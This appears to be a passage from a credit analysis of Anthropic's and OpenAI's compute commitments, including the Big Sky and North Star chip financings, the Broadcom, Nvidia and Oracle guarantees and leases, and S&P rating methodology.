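|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | 2 November | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing plus chip leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | 26 October | Mowshowitz's estimate of all compute commitments |
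| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September and leases not yet begun |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same items, updated |

The last figure is the best one to use, but it excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing under agreements that don't fix a dollar amount. Including those payments brings the total to more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre operator's power contract and publicly promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

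### When the payments fall due

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which should include the first year's payments, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. The heaviest payments therefore fall within the life of a five-year bond.

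Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace would come to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments alone. Staff and other costs came to about $4.7 billion more in the third quarter, excluding compute, share-based pay and the donation charge. If compute costs stayed at 58% of revenue, where the company roughly breaks even, commitments of $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times the current pace. Revenue would reach that level in two years if it grew 15% a quarter, or in nearly three years at 10%.

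Anthropic's cash gives it a lot of time, though. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs stayed at about $19 billion, the company would take in about $288 billion and pay out about $532 billion by the end of 2030. Its $249 billion would just cover the $244 billion shortfall. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the money would run out in early 2030. This rough test leaves out interest, tax, debt repayments and any further computing that Anthropic might need to keep up with competitors, and it assumes that the company cancels nothing. Still, it suggests that lenders should worry more about a fall in sales than about slower growth.

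Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations. Anthropic's commitments and unstarted leases came to about $105 billion at the end of that month, and the total is now more than eight times as large. The company may still be following the same rule with higher forecasts. Its sales have grown enough to justify raising them, but a lender would want to see the new low-growth forecast.

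### What Anthropic could cancel

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to agreements that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. The remaining roughly $680 billion belongs to agreements that are harder to end. Some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. However, Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

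Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic was bound to pay for only about three months, or $3.75 billion. The clause also made Anthropic's supply of computing less certain, because SpaceX could leave too.

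Anthropic's longest contracts are for power and buildings. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise annually and no cap on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on to Anthropic. The chip leases with Broadcom last five years. Anthropic could therefore let its chip leases end and still owe payments for the building and power plant that served those chips.

Accounts of the filing don't establish whether Anthropic could resell capacity it no longer needed. If it could, the price would depend on why it was selling. A competitor that had taken Anthropic's customers would probably want the capacity, but if demand for AI had fallen across the industry, other developers would also have too much.

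### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so the figures here come from press reports rather than published accounts. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, not counting any costs it chose to leave out of the adjusted loss.

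The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. A figure of $70 billion circulated in September, but unnamed sources later told Axios that it included the full value of sales made through partners. Anthropic uses that method in its own accounts.

Microsoft's reported results provide a check, because the company owns about 27% of OpenAI and records a share of its losses. In the quarter to September 2025, that share reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, which implies that OpenAI lost around $11.5 billion. Some of that loss was probably non-cash, and the figure is a year old, but it does not rely on an anonymous source.

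OpenAI has raised more money than Anthropic had raised before its IPO. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counts over $180 billion for OpenAI and over $130 billion for Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*. OpenAI's March round was $122 billion, according to the reference site Your AI Reference (2026), but OpenAI did not receive all of it upfront. Amazon, for example, pledged $50 billion and made $35 billion of it conditional. The amount OpenAI has left is not public.

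OpenAI's commitments are even less certain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the first may include plans that it could still drop. OpenAI has announced some of the contracts, including $250 billion with Microsoft and more than $300 billion with Oracle, but may have changed their terms since.

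### The two companies side by side

In the table, "reported" marks figures from press reports that OpenAI has not published itself.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion (reported) |
| Growth from a year earlier | About twelvefold | Almost threefold (reported) |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Profit of $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion (reported) |
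| First-half cash flow | About $3.9 billion | Not public |
| Cash and short-term investments | About $249 billion, adding November's proceeds to the September balance | Not public |
| Raised from private investors | Over $130 billion (PitchBook) | Over $180 billion (PitchBook) |
| Bank credit line | $15 billion | Over $5 billion (reported) |
| Other known debt | $6.2 billion of convertible notes (reported); $42 billion of notes for chip rent | Not public |
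| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion through 2045 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (Altman, November 2025); about $600 billion by 2030 (reported, unnamed sources) |
| Due within twelve months | $70.7 billion | Not public |

The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks. When a cloud provider sells Claude and keeps part of the price, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the provider's share as a cost. OpenAI's reported revenue appears to exclude the partner's share. If cloud providers kept 20% of such sales, an illustrative figure, excluding their share would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about a tenth. Its operating result would not change, because its costs would fall by the same amount. This accounting difference therefore can't explain the gap of more than $13 billion between the two companies' adjusted results, though the companies may define those results differently.

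## How have the companies borrowed without investment-grade ratings of their own?

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far relied mostly on their suppliers' credit to borrow. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt behind two large purchases of chips for Anthropic. Nvidia has promised to cover part of OpenAI's rent on a data centre planned in Ohio, and Oracle borrows in its own name to provide data centres for OpenAI. According to 许, Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June 2026, though that count must exclude the convertible notes Amazon holds.

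### How a chip financing works

Anthropic's two chip financings, code-named Big Sky and North Star, follow the same steps:

1. The financiers set up a new company, called a special purpose vehicle, that exists only to own the chips.
2. The vehicle borrows the purchase price in two layers. Senior lenders have the first claim on the rent and the chips, and junior lenders have the second.
3. The vehicle buys racks of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
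4. Anthropic leases the racks, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. Broadcom promises to cover a shortfall on the senior debt if Anthropic defaults. It promises the junior lenders nothing.

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google develops with Broadcom. Because the vehicle owns them, Anthropic's other creditors can't seize them if Anthropic goes bankrupt. Anthropic also avoids reporting the loans as its own. Before Big Sky closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported that the financiers intended to keep the deal off Anthropic's balance sheet. But the rent will appear on the balance sheet once the leases begin.

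### Who loses, and in what order, if Anthropic stops paying

The chip lenders would not necessarily lose money if Anthropic defaulted. Anthropic can't serve its customers without chips, and under American bankruptcy law a company that wants to keep leased equipment generally has to make up the missed rent and go on paying. A bankrupt Anthropic might therefore stop paying interest on ordinary bonds while still paying rent on its best chips. The lenders would risk serious losses if Anthropic no longer wanted the chips, either because its revenue had collapsed or because newer chips did the same work for much less money.

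The vehicle would then have to sell the racks. 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, relays Bloomberg's report that under North Star, Broadcom would owe the difference between 72.5% of the unpaid lease amounts and the racks' sale price. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion of rent unpaid, and the vehicle owed $29 billion to senior lenders and $11 billion to junior lenders. Broadcom would then cover any shortfall between the sale price and $29 billion.

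| Racks sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $34 billion | $6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $29 billion | $11 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $11 billion | $14 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $11 billion | $24 billion | Nothing |

The junior lenders lose first, then Broadcom. The senior lenders lose money only if Broadcom can't pay either, which is why they look mainly at Broadcom's credit and hardly at Anthropic's. (The example is simplified. Rent covers interest as well as principal, so unpaid rent would normally exceed the debt, and the vehicle could also claim the unpaid rent from Anthropic in bankruptcy and perhaps recover some of it.)

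Big Sky's guarantee has somewhat different terms. Broadcom's quarterly report (2026) describes a backstop for a customer's lease payments over five years, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The exposure rises as Broadcom's partner installs the racks and falls as the customer pays rent. After a default, Broadcom could sell the racks or take over the lease, which would make sense if it could find another user for them.

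Nobody knows what used racks would sell for in such a sale. Google would be the obvious buyer because it runs its own services on TPUs. Far fewer companies have software ready for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, so Google would know that the seller had few other offers.

### Big Sky

Broadcom (2026) announced Big Sky on 9 June with two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone. The $35 billion was to pay for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity at sites run by Fluidstack, a data-centre operator. (The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

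The junior layer came to about $4.4 billion and yielded roughly 8.5%, according to 许, while the senior debt paid 5.75%. That leaves around $30.6 billion of senior debt, slightly more than the maximum Broadcom agreed to cover.

On $4.4 billion, the gap of 2.75 percentage points between the two yields costs $121 million a year, which Anthropic presumably pays through its rent. According to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, the vehicle draws the money over several years. The extra cost therefore reaches $121 million a year only once the vehicle has drawn the whole junior layer, and it falls as the vehicle repays.

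An investment-grade rating would not have saved Anthropic all of that, because part of the gap compensates junior lenders for ranking behind $30.6 billion of senior debt. Calculating that part would require the price of an unguaranteed senior loan to Anthropic, and Big Sky didn't include such a loan.

Broadcom's guarantee affects the total cost more than the junior layer does. With it, the $35 billion costs an average of about 6.1%. If the senior lenders had also demanded 8.5%, the vehicle would have paid another $840 million a year. The guarantee probably saves less than this, because senior lenders would have had first claim on the chips even without it.

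At an average interest rate of 6.1%, repaying $35 billion in equal payments over five years would require about $8.3 billion a year in rent. The payment schedule is not public, and the rent may not cover all of the debt, in which case the vehicle would have to repay the rest by selling or re-leasing the chips.

### North Star

Four months later, Anthropic's financiers sought nearly twice as much. *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) described a $60 billion package for about 1.5 gigawatts of Google's chips. The package had grown to $63 billion by 26 October, when the companies announced the deal, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Deliveries begin in 2027.

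| | Big Sky | North Star |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 9 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Capacity | More than 1 gigawatt | About 1.5 gigawatts |
| Senior debt | About $30.6 billion at 5.75% | $42 billion to $43.5 billion; rate not reported |
| Junior debt | About $4.4 billion at roughly 8.5% | $18 billion or slightly more; over 10% on Blackstone's share |
| Main financiers | Apollo, with Blackstone | Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (senior); Blackstone (junior) |

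Reports differ on how the $63 billion is split between senior and junior debt. 董 reports about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, which add up to only $60 billion. Two people told Reuters that the senior debt was about $43.5 billion, which would leave $19.5 billion of junior debt. Blackstone committed $9 billion to the junior debt, half of 董's $18 billion figure.

Blackstone's return of more than 10% is a total return, which can include fees and a discount on the purchase price, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 8.5% yield on Big Sky. Still, the difference is large, and North Star's structure should have led to a lower return than Big Sky's. Junior debt makes up almost 30% of North Star but only about 13% of Big Sky. If the racks sold for 87% of the total debt, Big Sky's junior lenders would lose everything, whereas North Star's would still recover more than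 half of their money.

So the higher return probably reflects the state of the market more than the risk of this deal. Chang points to the rising cost of financing AI infrastructure. The arrangers also had to sell at least four times as much junior debt as in Big Sky, after a year in which AI-related financing worldwide passed $455 billion, by Bloomberg's count.

The senior debt was also hard to arrange, even with Broadcom backing it. 董, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some banks considered pulling out because the pay no longer seemed to cover the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the debt as investment-grade bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have promised a ceiling on the loan's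 interest rate, so if market rates rise sharply before the sale, they will have to sell at a loss or keep the loans.

### What Broadcom has promised, and what it gets

The vehicle buys the chips with borrowed money, so Broadcom gets sales without waiting for years of rent, and Anthropic gets the chips without finding tens of billions of dollars in advance. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts that the company was helping the two labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and their upfront investments, SiliconANGLE reported. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double to $115 billion over the next year and to double again the year after.

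The profit on those sales offsets much of the risk. Broadcom's chip division earned an operating profit of $9.3 billion on $15.0 billion of revenue in the quarter to early May, or 62%, before share-based pay and some other costs. Full racks contain many parts made by other companies, so the margin on them is probably lower. If it is 40%, Broadcom would earn about $25 billion on $63 billion of equipment. If Anthropic defaulted on the first day and the racks were worthless, Broadcom would owe about $46 billion, or 72.5% of $63 billion. Interest would make the lease amounts, and so this maximum, somewhat higher. After two years of level rent payments, the maximum would fall to about $27 billion, little more than the profit. On these assumptions, Broadcom would lose heavily only if Anthropic defaulted early and the racks sold for very little.

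The two guarantees together could reach about $75 billion, more than the $66.7 billion Broadcom had borrowed itself. Broadcom generated $18.8 billion of cash from operations in the six months to early May, so it could probably pay a large claim over a few years. Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned, according to KSL, that its risk would increase if it did several such deals in quick succession.

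But the claim would probably come when Broadcom's chip sales and the resale price of its racks were also falling. Broadcom's software division, which earned $5.6 billion of operating profit in the same quarter, gives lenders some protection.

### Notes in place of rent

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of convertible notes as payment for chip rent. These notes are separate from North Star's senior debt, which is reportedly the same size. According to Rijo, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under an equipment lease, and Anthropic can issue a note for the fee instead of paying it. Anthropic can't take the money in cash or use it for anything else.

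Most notes carry interest of 9% a year, compounded quarterly, but those issued during what the agreement calls a breach period carry 13%. After five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

The full cost may be higher than 9%, because Broadcom can take shares instead of repayment if Anthropic's share price rises far enough. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the financing agreements it published, so outsiders can't calculate what this option is worth.

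Anthropic expects to pay more than $125.2 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to 董, so the notes could cover at most about a third of that. They also suit Big Sky and North Star poorly, because lenders there need the rent in cash. Accounts of the agreements don't explain how the lease behind the notes relates to the leases in those deals.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio

OpenAI's largest known arrangement of this kind covers buildings and power rather than chips. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of US$250 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The project would be OpenAI's first step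 toward controlling its own data centres instead of renting from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

The deal that Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August was much smaller. It covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, with an option on another 3.75. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) caps the guarantees at $105 billion, which is less than its recent net income over two quarters.

According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it must try to sell the site. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. That promise is worth something if OpenAI abandons the site while it still has money, but very little if OpenAI is bankrupt.

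According to Nvidia's own report, its guarantees cover only defined portions of the lease and power payments, so the amount guaranteed depends partly on what OpenAI owes. Dina's headline therefore overstates the difference between covering buildings and covering OpenAI. The report is the better guide to the contract, though in both accounts Nvidia has not promised to pay everything OpenAI owes.

The guarantees end if OpenAI achieves "a satisfactory credit rating", a phrase Nvidia's report doesn't define. Investment grade is a natural reading, but the contract could require a higher grade or ratings from more than one agency.

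SB Energy plans to build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases, the first due in 2028, and each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease for that phase begins. OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027. If it received a satisfactory rating within a few months of listing, Nvidia's guarantee could end before covering any rent.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to Webull, and the 20-year lease leaves time for several generations. The guarantee doesn't cover this hardware, so OpenAI or a partner still has to fund it. By Nvidia's estimate, the first generation alone would cost more than the guarantee is worth. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

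Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's credit helps create demand for its own products. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) describes concern that this demand is artificial. That depends on whether OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to cover the rent and the chips. If they do, the guarantee will have brought forward sales that Nvidia would have made anyway. If they don't, Nvidia will have sold chips partly at its own risk.

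Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, said that July's reports pushed the price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years from 0.40% to 0.82% a year. At those rates, the annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's bonds would have risen from $40,000 to $82,000. The increase was a response to the proposed $250 billion guarantee, though other news may have contributed. It suggests that investors had already begun to treat part of OpenAI's credit risk as Nvidia's.

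### Oracle borrows, and OpenAI rents

Oracle takes on debt itself and sells computing to OpenAI, rather than guaranteeing OpenAI's debts. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. Oracle leases data centres from developers, fills them with chips and charges OpenAI to use them. The developers' lenders rely on Oracle's promise to pay rent, while Oracle's bondholders rely on the credit of the whole company.

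If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to keep paying its landlords and lenders while it looked for other customers. Oracle could also still owe rent on some buildings a decade after OpenAI's contract ends. In December 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and with terms of 15 to 19 years, though not all of that capacity is for OpenAI.

OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. OpenAI may have renegotiated since 2025, and payments probably start low and rise. Even so, Oracle is taking a large risk on OpenAI's growth. In February 2026, Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shares and similar securities, which limited how much debt it added. Its credit rating has since fallen.

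In return, Oracle receives the full price of the service and keeps whatever remains after its costs. Nvidia and Broadcom profit when they sell the chips, but Oracle has to collect from OpenAI for years before it knows whether it made money on the deal.

### What an investment-grade rating would replace

The Ohio guarantee is the only one of these arrangements known to end if OpenAI gets a rating. SB Energy and its lenders would then rely on OpenAI's own promise to pay. It is unclear from Nvidia's report whether Nvidia's exclusive right to supply chips to the site would end too. If it didn't, OpenAI would still have to use Nvidia's chips there in exchange for a guarantee it no longer needed.

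Accounts of Big Sky and North Star mention no similar clause, so Broadcom's guarantees would probably stay in place until Anthropic had paid the rent or the vehicles had refinanced. A rating would matter more for the next purchase, because Anthropic could then sell its own bonds and buy the chips outright, or a vehicle could borrow against Anthropic's rent without a guarantor.

An investment-grade rating would not necessarily make Anthropic's senior debt cheaper. At BBB-, Anthropic would still be a weaker borrower than Broadcom, and lenders would probably charge it more than on debt that Broadcom guarantees. The larger savings would come from replacing the junior debt and the convertible notes. If Anthropic could sell ordinary bonds at 6.5%, replacing Big Sky's junior debt at 8.5%, $18 billion of North Star's at 10% and $42 billion of convertible notes at 9% would save about $1.8 billion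 a year in interest. More than half of that would come from the notes, which Anthropic may never use in full, and the estimate excludes any penalty for early repayment.

A rating would let OpenAI borrow and build without Oracle, but OpenAI would still be bound by the contract it has already signed.

The suppliers also can't keep backing the AI developers' borrowing with their own credit indefinitely. Broadcom set up the programme behind Big Sky to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At roughly Big Sky's price of $35 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost around $700 billion, and guarantees covering the same share as in Big Sky would total about $580 billion. Broadcom's operations generate less than $40 billion of cash a year. Long before the programme reached that size, lenders would have to start lending on the developers' own credit,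 or the developers would have to pay for more of the chips with their own cash.

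## How do rating agencies judge a company like this?

S&P's analysts score how risky a company's business is, then how large its debts are relative to its cash flow. They combine the two scores into a starting grade, which they can adjust by a few notches. A weak business score would rule out an investment-grade starting point for Anthropic, and S&P would also generally not subtract the company's roughly $249 billion of cash from its debts.

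### Business risk

S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2024) describes how the agency rates nonfinancial companies. Analysts place a company's business in one of six categories: excellent, strong, satisfactory, fair, weak or vulnerable. They base this on the risks of its industry and of the countries where it operates, and on its competitive position, which includes its advantages over rivals, scale and diversity, efficiency and profits. Country risk makes little difference to a company that operates mainly in the United States.

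S&P wants profits to be steady as well as high. If a company has at least seven years of annual results, analysts fit a trend line through its profits and measure how far the results deviate from it. Anthropic began in 2021, so analysts would have to use a similar company's record or their own judgement.

The rules let analysts mark a company down if its part of the industry is prone to technological disruption that past results don't show. Analysts can also mark it down for growing much faster than its industry, on the grounds that such growth is often unsustainable or comes from risky strategies. The growth that attracts shareholders to Anthropic could therefore hurt this part of its score, though the company could still do well on competitive advantage and scale.

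### Financial risk

S&P bases the financial score mainly on the ratio of debt to EBITDA and the ratio of funds from operations (FFO) to debt. EBITDA is revenue minus operating costs, before subtracting interest, tax, or depreciation and amortization (the yearly charges that spread an asset's cost over its life). S&P also adds back the cost of paying employees in shares. FFO is EBITDA minus the interest and tax that the company pays in cash.

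For example, a company with EBITDA of $10 billion that pays $1 billion of interest and $1 billion of tax has FFO of $8 billion. If it owes $25 billion, its FFO is 32% of its debt, and its debt is 2.5 times its EBITDA. Both ratios are "intermediate" on S&P's standard scale.

| Financial risk | FFO to debt | Debt to EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Over 60% | Under 1.5 |
| Modest | 45% to 60% | 1.5 to 2 |
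| Intermediate | 30% to 45% | 2 to 3 |
| Significant | 20% to 30% | 3 to 4 |
| Aggressive | 12% to 20% | 4 to 5 |
| Highly leveraged | Under 12% | Over 5 |

S&P has more lenient thresholds for industries with very low risk, but an AI developer would probably face the standard ones.

S&P's analysts normally average five years of ratios, giving the two past years a combined weight of 25% and the current year and two years of forecasts the other 75%. If they expect negative cash flow, they generally leave out the past years and weight the current year and the next two at 30%, 40% and 30%. An AI developer's score would therefore depend mainly on S&P's forecasts.

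S&P gives less weight to free cash flow when a company's revenue is growing by more than 8% a year, not counting price rises, because investment in growth distorts the measure. It gives free cash flow more weight when a company spends over 10% of its sales on long-lived assets. Anthropic easily passes the growth test, and it spent only about 3% of its first-half revenue on property and equipment because it rents its data centres and chips. An analyst who followed both rules literally would therefore give little weight to Anthropic's free cash flow, even though the company has promised to spend $900.9 billion.

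Analysts also allow for bad years. They generally move a company's financial score one category worse if they think a downturn would cut its EBITDA by about 30%, and two categories worse if they think the cut would be about 50%. A company that looks "modest" in a good year could therefore be scored "significant".

### The starting grade

The next table shows how S&P combines the two scores. Where the table lists two grades, analysts choose one based on whether the company is near the top or bottom of its category.

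| Business risk | Minimal | Modest | Intermediate | Significant | Aggressive | Highly leveraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | AAA/AA+ | AA | A+/A | A- | BBB | BBB-/BB+ |
| Strong | AA/AA- | A+/A | A-/BBB+ | BBB | BB+ | BB |
| Satisfactory | A/A- | BBB+ | BBB/BBB- | BBB-/BB+ | BB | B+ |
| Fair | BBB/BBB- | BBB- | BB+ | BB | BB- | B |
| Weak | BB+ | BB+ | BB | BB- | B+ | B/B- |
| Vulnerable | BB- | BB- | BB-/B+ | B+ | B | B- |

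A company with a weak business can't start at investment grade, however little it owes. A company with a fair business must owe less than twice its EBITDA to start there, while one with a satisfactory business can owe up to three times, and perhaps four.

Oracle can carry more debt than that. When S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on 9 July 2026, it forecast debt of about 4.5 times EBITDA for the year to May 2027, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Debt that high is "aggressive" on the standard scale, which suggests that S&P still considers Oracle's business strong or better. Oracle has sold databases to large companies for decades. An AI developer with a lower business score would have to borrow much less relative to its earnings to get the same rating.

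### Adjustments to the starting grade

| Factor | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Capital structure: when debts fall due, in what currency, at what kind of interest rate | Up 1 or 2 notches; down 1, 2 or more |
| Financial policy: what managers are likely to do with debt in future | Up 1; down as many as 3 |
| Liquidity: cash coming in against cash going out | No increase for companies at BB- or above; a cap of BB+ if liquidity is less than adequate |
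| Management and governance | No increase at investment grade, and sometimes 1 notch below it; down 1, 2 or more |
| Comparison with similar companies | Up or down 1 |

S&P also has an upward adjustment for diversification, but only for conglomerates with at least three separate lines of business.

Anthropic's cash would not raise its rating in the liquidity step, but that step could lower the rating later. S&P Global Ratings measures cash flow after lease payments when it assesses liquidity, and rent will take more of Anthropic's incoming cash as its leases begin.

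Anthropic's prospectus contains almost nothing about financial policy. Publicly promising to limit its debt could help its rating. S&P took Oracle's planned $20 billion share sale as a sign that the company was committed to staying investment grade. Analysts would also have to consider Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The peer comparison could decide the rating if Anthropic is on the line between BB+ and BBB-.

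### Where Moody's and Fitch differ

All three agencies compare cash flow with debt, but they prefer different ratios. Lapson (2022), in testimony about the Texas power company Oncor, listed the main ratio each agency used for that company. S&P used funds from operations (FFO) to debt, and Fitch used nearly the inverse, debt to FFO. Moody's divided operating cash flow by debt, excluding swings in working capital, such as those caused by customers paying late.

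Other differences would matter more for Anthropic. Moody's generally uses total debt in its ratios and considers cash separately. Fitch treats rent as an operating cost rather than debt in most industries, but makes exceptions for businesses that lease heavily. A company with enormous cash holdings and leases could therefore look quite different to the three agencies.

### What counts as debt

S&P adjusts the debt figure in a company's accounts. S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2019), a separate document on ratios and adjustments, explains what the agency adds and removes.

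S&P Global Ratings subtracts from a company's debt any cash and investments the company could quickly use to repay lenders. According to its guidance for analysts, it generally won't do this if the business is weak or vulnerable, or if a private equity firm owns the business. Even then, it subtracts money it believes managers will use to repay debt falling due.

For convertible notes and similar securities, S&P decides how closely each one resembles shares, then counts all, half or none of it as debt. It tries to measure debt by what the company borrowed plus unpaid interest, not by market value. Amazon's notes would therefore count as at most about $6.2 billion of debt, and S&P would normally ignore the paper losses on them. Anthropic could also issue up to $77 billion of notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, according to 董. Those would count only once issued.

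When a company guarantees someone else's debt, S&P usually adds the guaranteed amount to the company's own debt. It makes an exception if the other party is rated investment grade (BBB- or better). This gives Broadcom an interest in Anthropic's rating. If S&P raised Anthropic to investment grade, it could leave up to $75 billion of guarantees out of Broadcom's debt.

Once a lease has begun, S&P generally adds the lease liability on the balance sheet to the company's debt. It also treats the rent as interest and depreciation instead of an operating cost, which raises EBITDA. The treatment of leases that haven't begun is less clear. S&P's rules count commitments to use long-lived assets as debt if "the benefits of ownership are accruing to the company", but exclude purchases of goods or services that the company hasn't received. A tenant gets no benefit from a data centre that is still being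 built, so the lease probably doesn't count as debt yet. However, S&P may count some take-or-pay contracts.

S&P probably counts each of Oracle's leases as debt only once the lease begins, although PPC Land reports that the agency added $260 billion of leases beginning between fiscal 2027 and 2029 to Oracle's debt, plus $13 billion of purchase obligations, mainly for power. With the $168 billion of debt that 鲍 reports, the total is $441 billion. For that to equal 4.5 times EBITDA, S&P's ratio for fiscal 2027, Oracle would need EBITDA of $98 billion. Its revenue last year was only about $67 billion, judging by 鲍's figures for its profit and margin, so S&P can't have included all the leases in that ratio.

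In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, Moody's (2026) wrote that it adds leases to a company's adjusted debt when they begin. At the end of 2025, the five largest US cloud companies, or hyperscalers, had $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than all their adjusted debt. Later in 2026, the bond manager PIMCO put the hyperscalers' total at $822 billion. Anthropic had $321.4 billion of such leases at the end of June, 39% of PIMCO's figure.

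Moody's also warned that accounts can understate these obligations even after a lease begins. Meta signed four-year leases on a data-centre campus for $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to 20 years. If it leaves early and the campus is worth less than a set threshold, which starts at $28 billion, Meta may have to pay the shortfall. Meta recorded no liability for this guarantee because it didn't consider a payment probable. Moody's may add its own estimate of the liability in such cases.

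### Anthropic's ratio, worked two ways

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion of cash and owed $6.2 billion on its convertible notes. If S&P subtracted the cash, the company would have no net debt and its financial risk would be "minimal". S&P would also add the leases on the balance sheet, but these would have to exceed $106 billion for Anthropic to have net debt. The leases were almost certainly much smaller than that, because Anthropic spent only about $9 billion on computing in the half-year.

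The result is very different if all $321.4 billion of future leases count as debt and no cash is subtracted from it. Anthropic's cash flow was about $3.9 billion in the first half, or $7.8 billion annualized.

$7.8 billion ÷ ($6.2 billion + $321.4 billion) = 2.4%

S&P's lowest category begins at 12%. Cash flow differs slightly from FFO, but not enough to matter here. Subtracting the $249 billion of cash held after the November share sale would raise the ratio only to 10%.

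This is an extreme case that S&P's published method would not produce. It compares years of future rent with cash flow that Anthropic earned before it had the computers. It also doesn't discount future rent, even though a dollar due in 2031 is a smaller burden than a dollar due today.

Under the published method, debt and EBITDA both rise when a lease begins. Suppose Anthropic leases chips for five years at $20 billion a year and breaks even after paying the rent. At a 7% discount rate, the lease adds $82 billion to debt. The rent doesn't count as an operating cost, so EBITDA is $20 billion and debt is 4.1 times EBITDA. About $5.7 billion of the first year's rent counts as interest, leaving FFO of $14.3 billion, or 17% of debt. Both ratios fall in the "aggressive" category.

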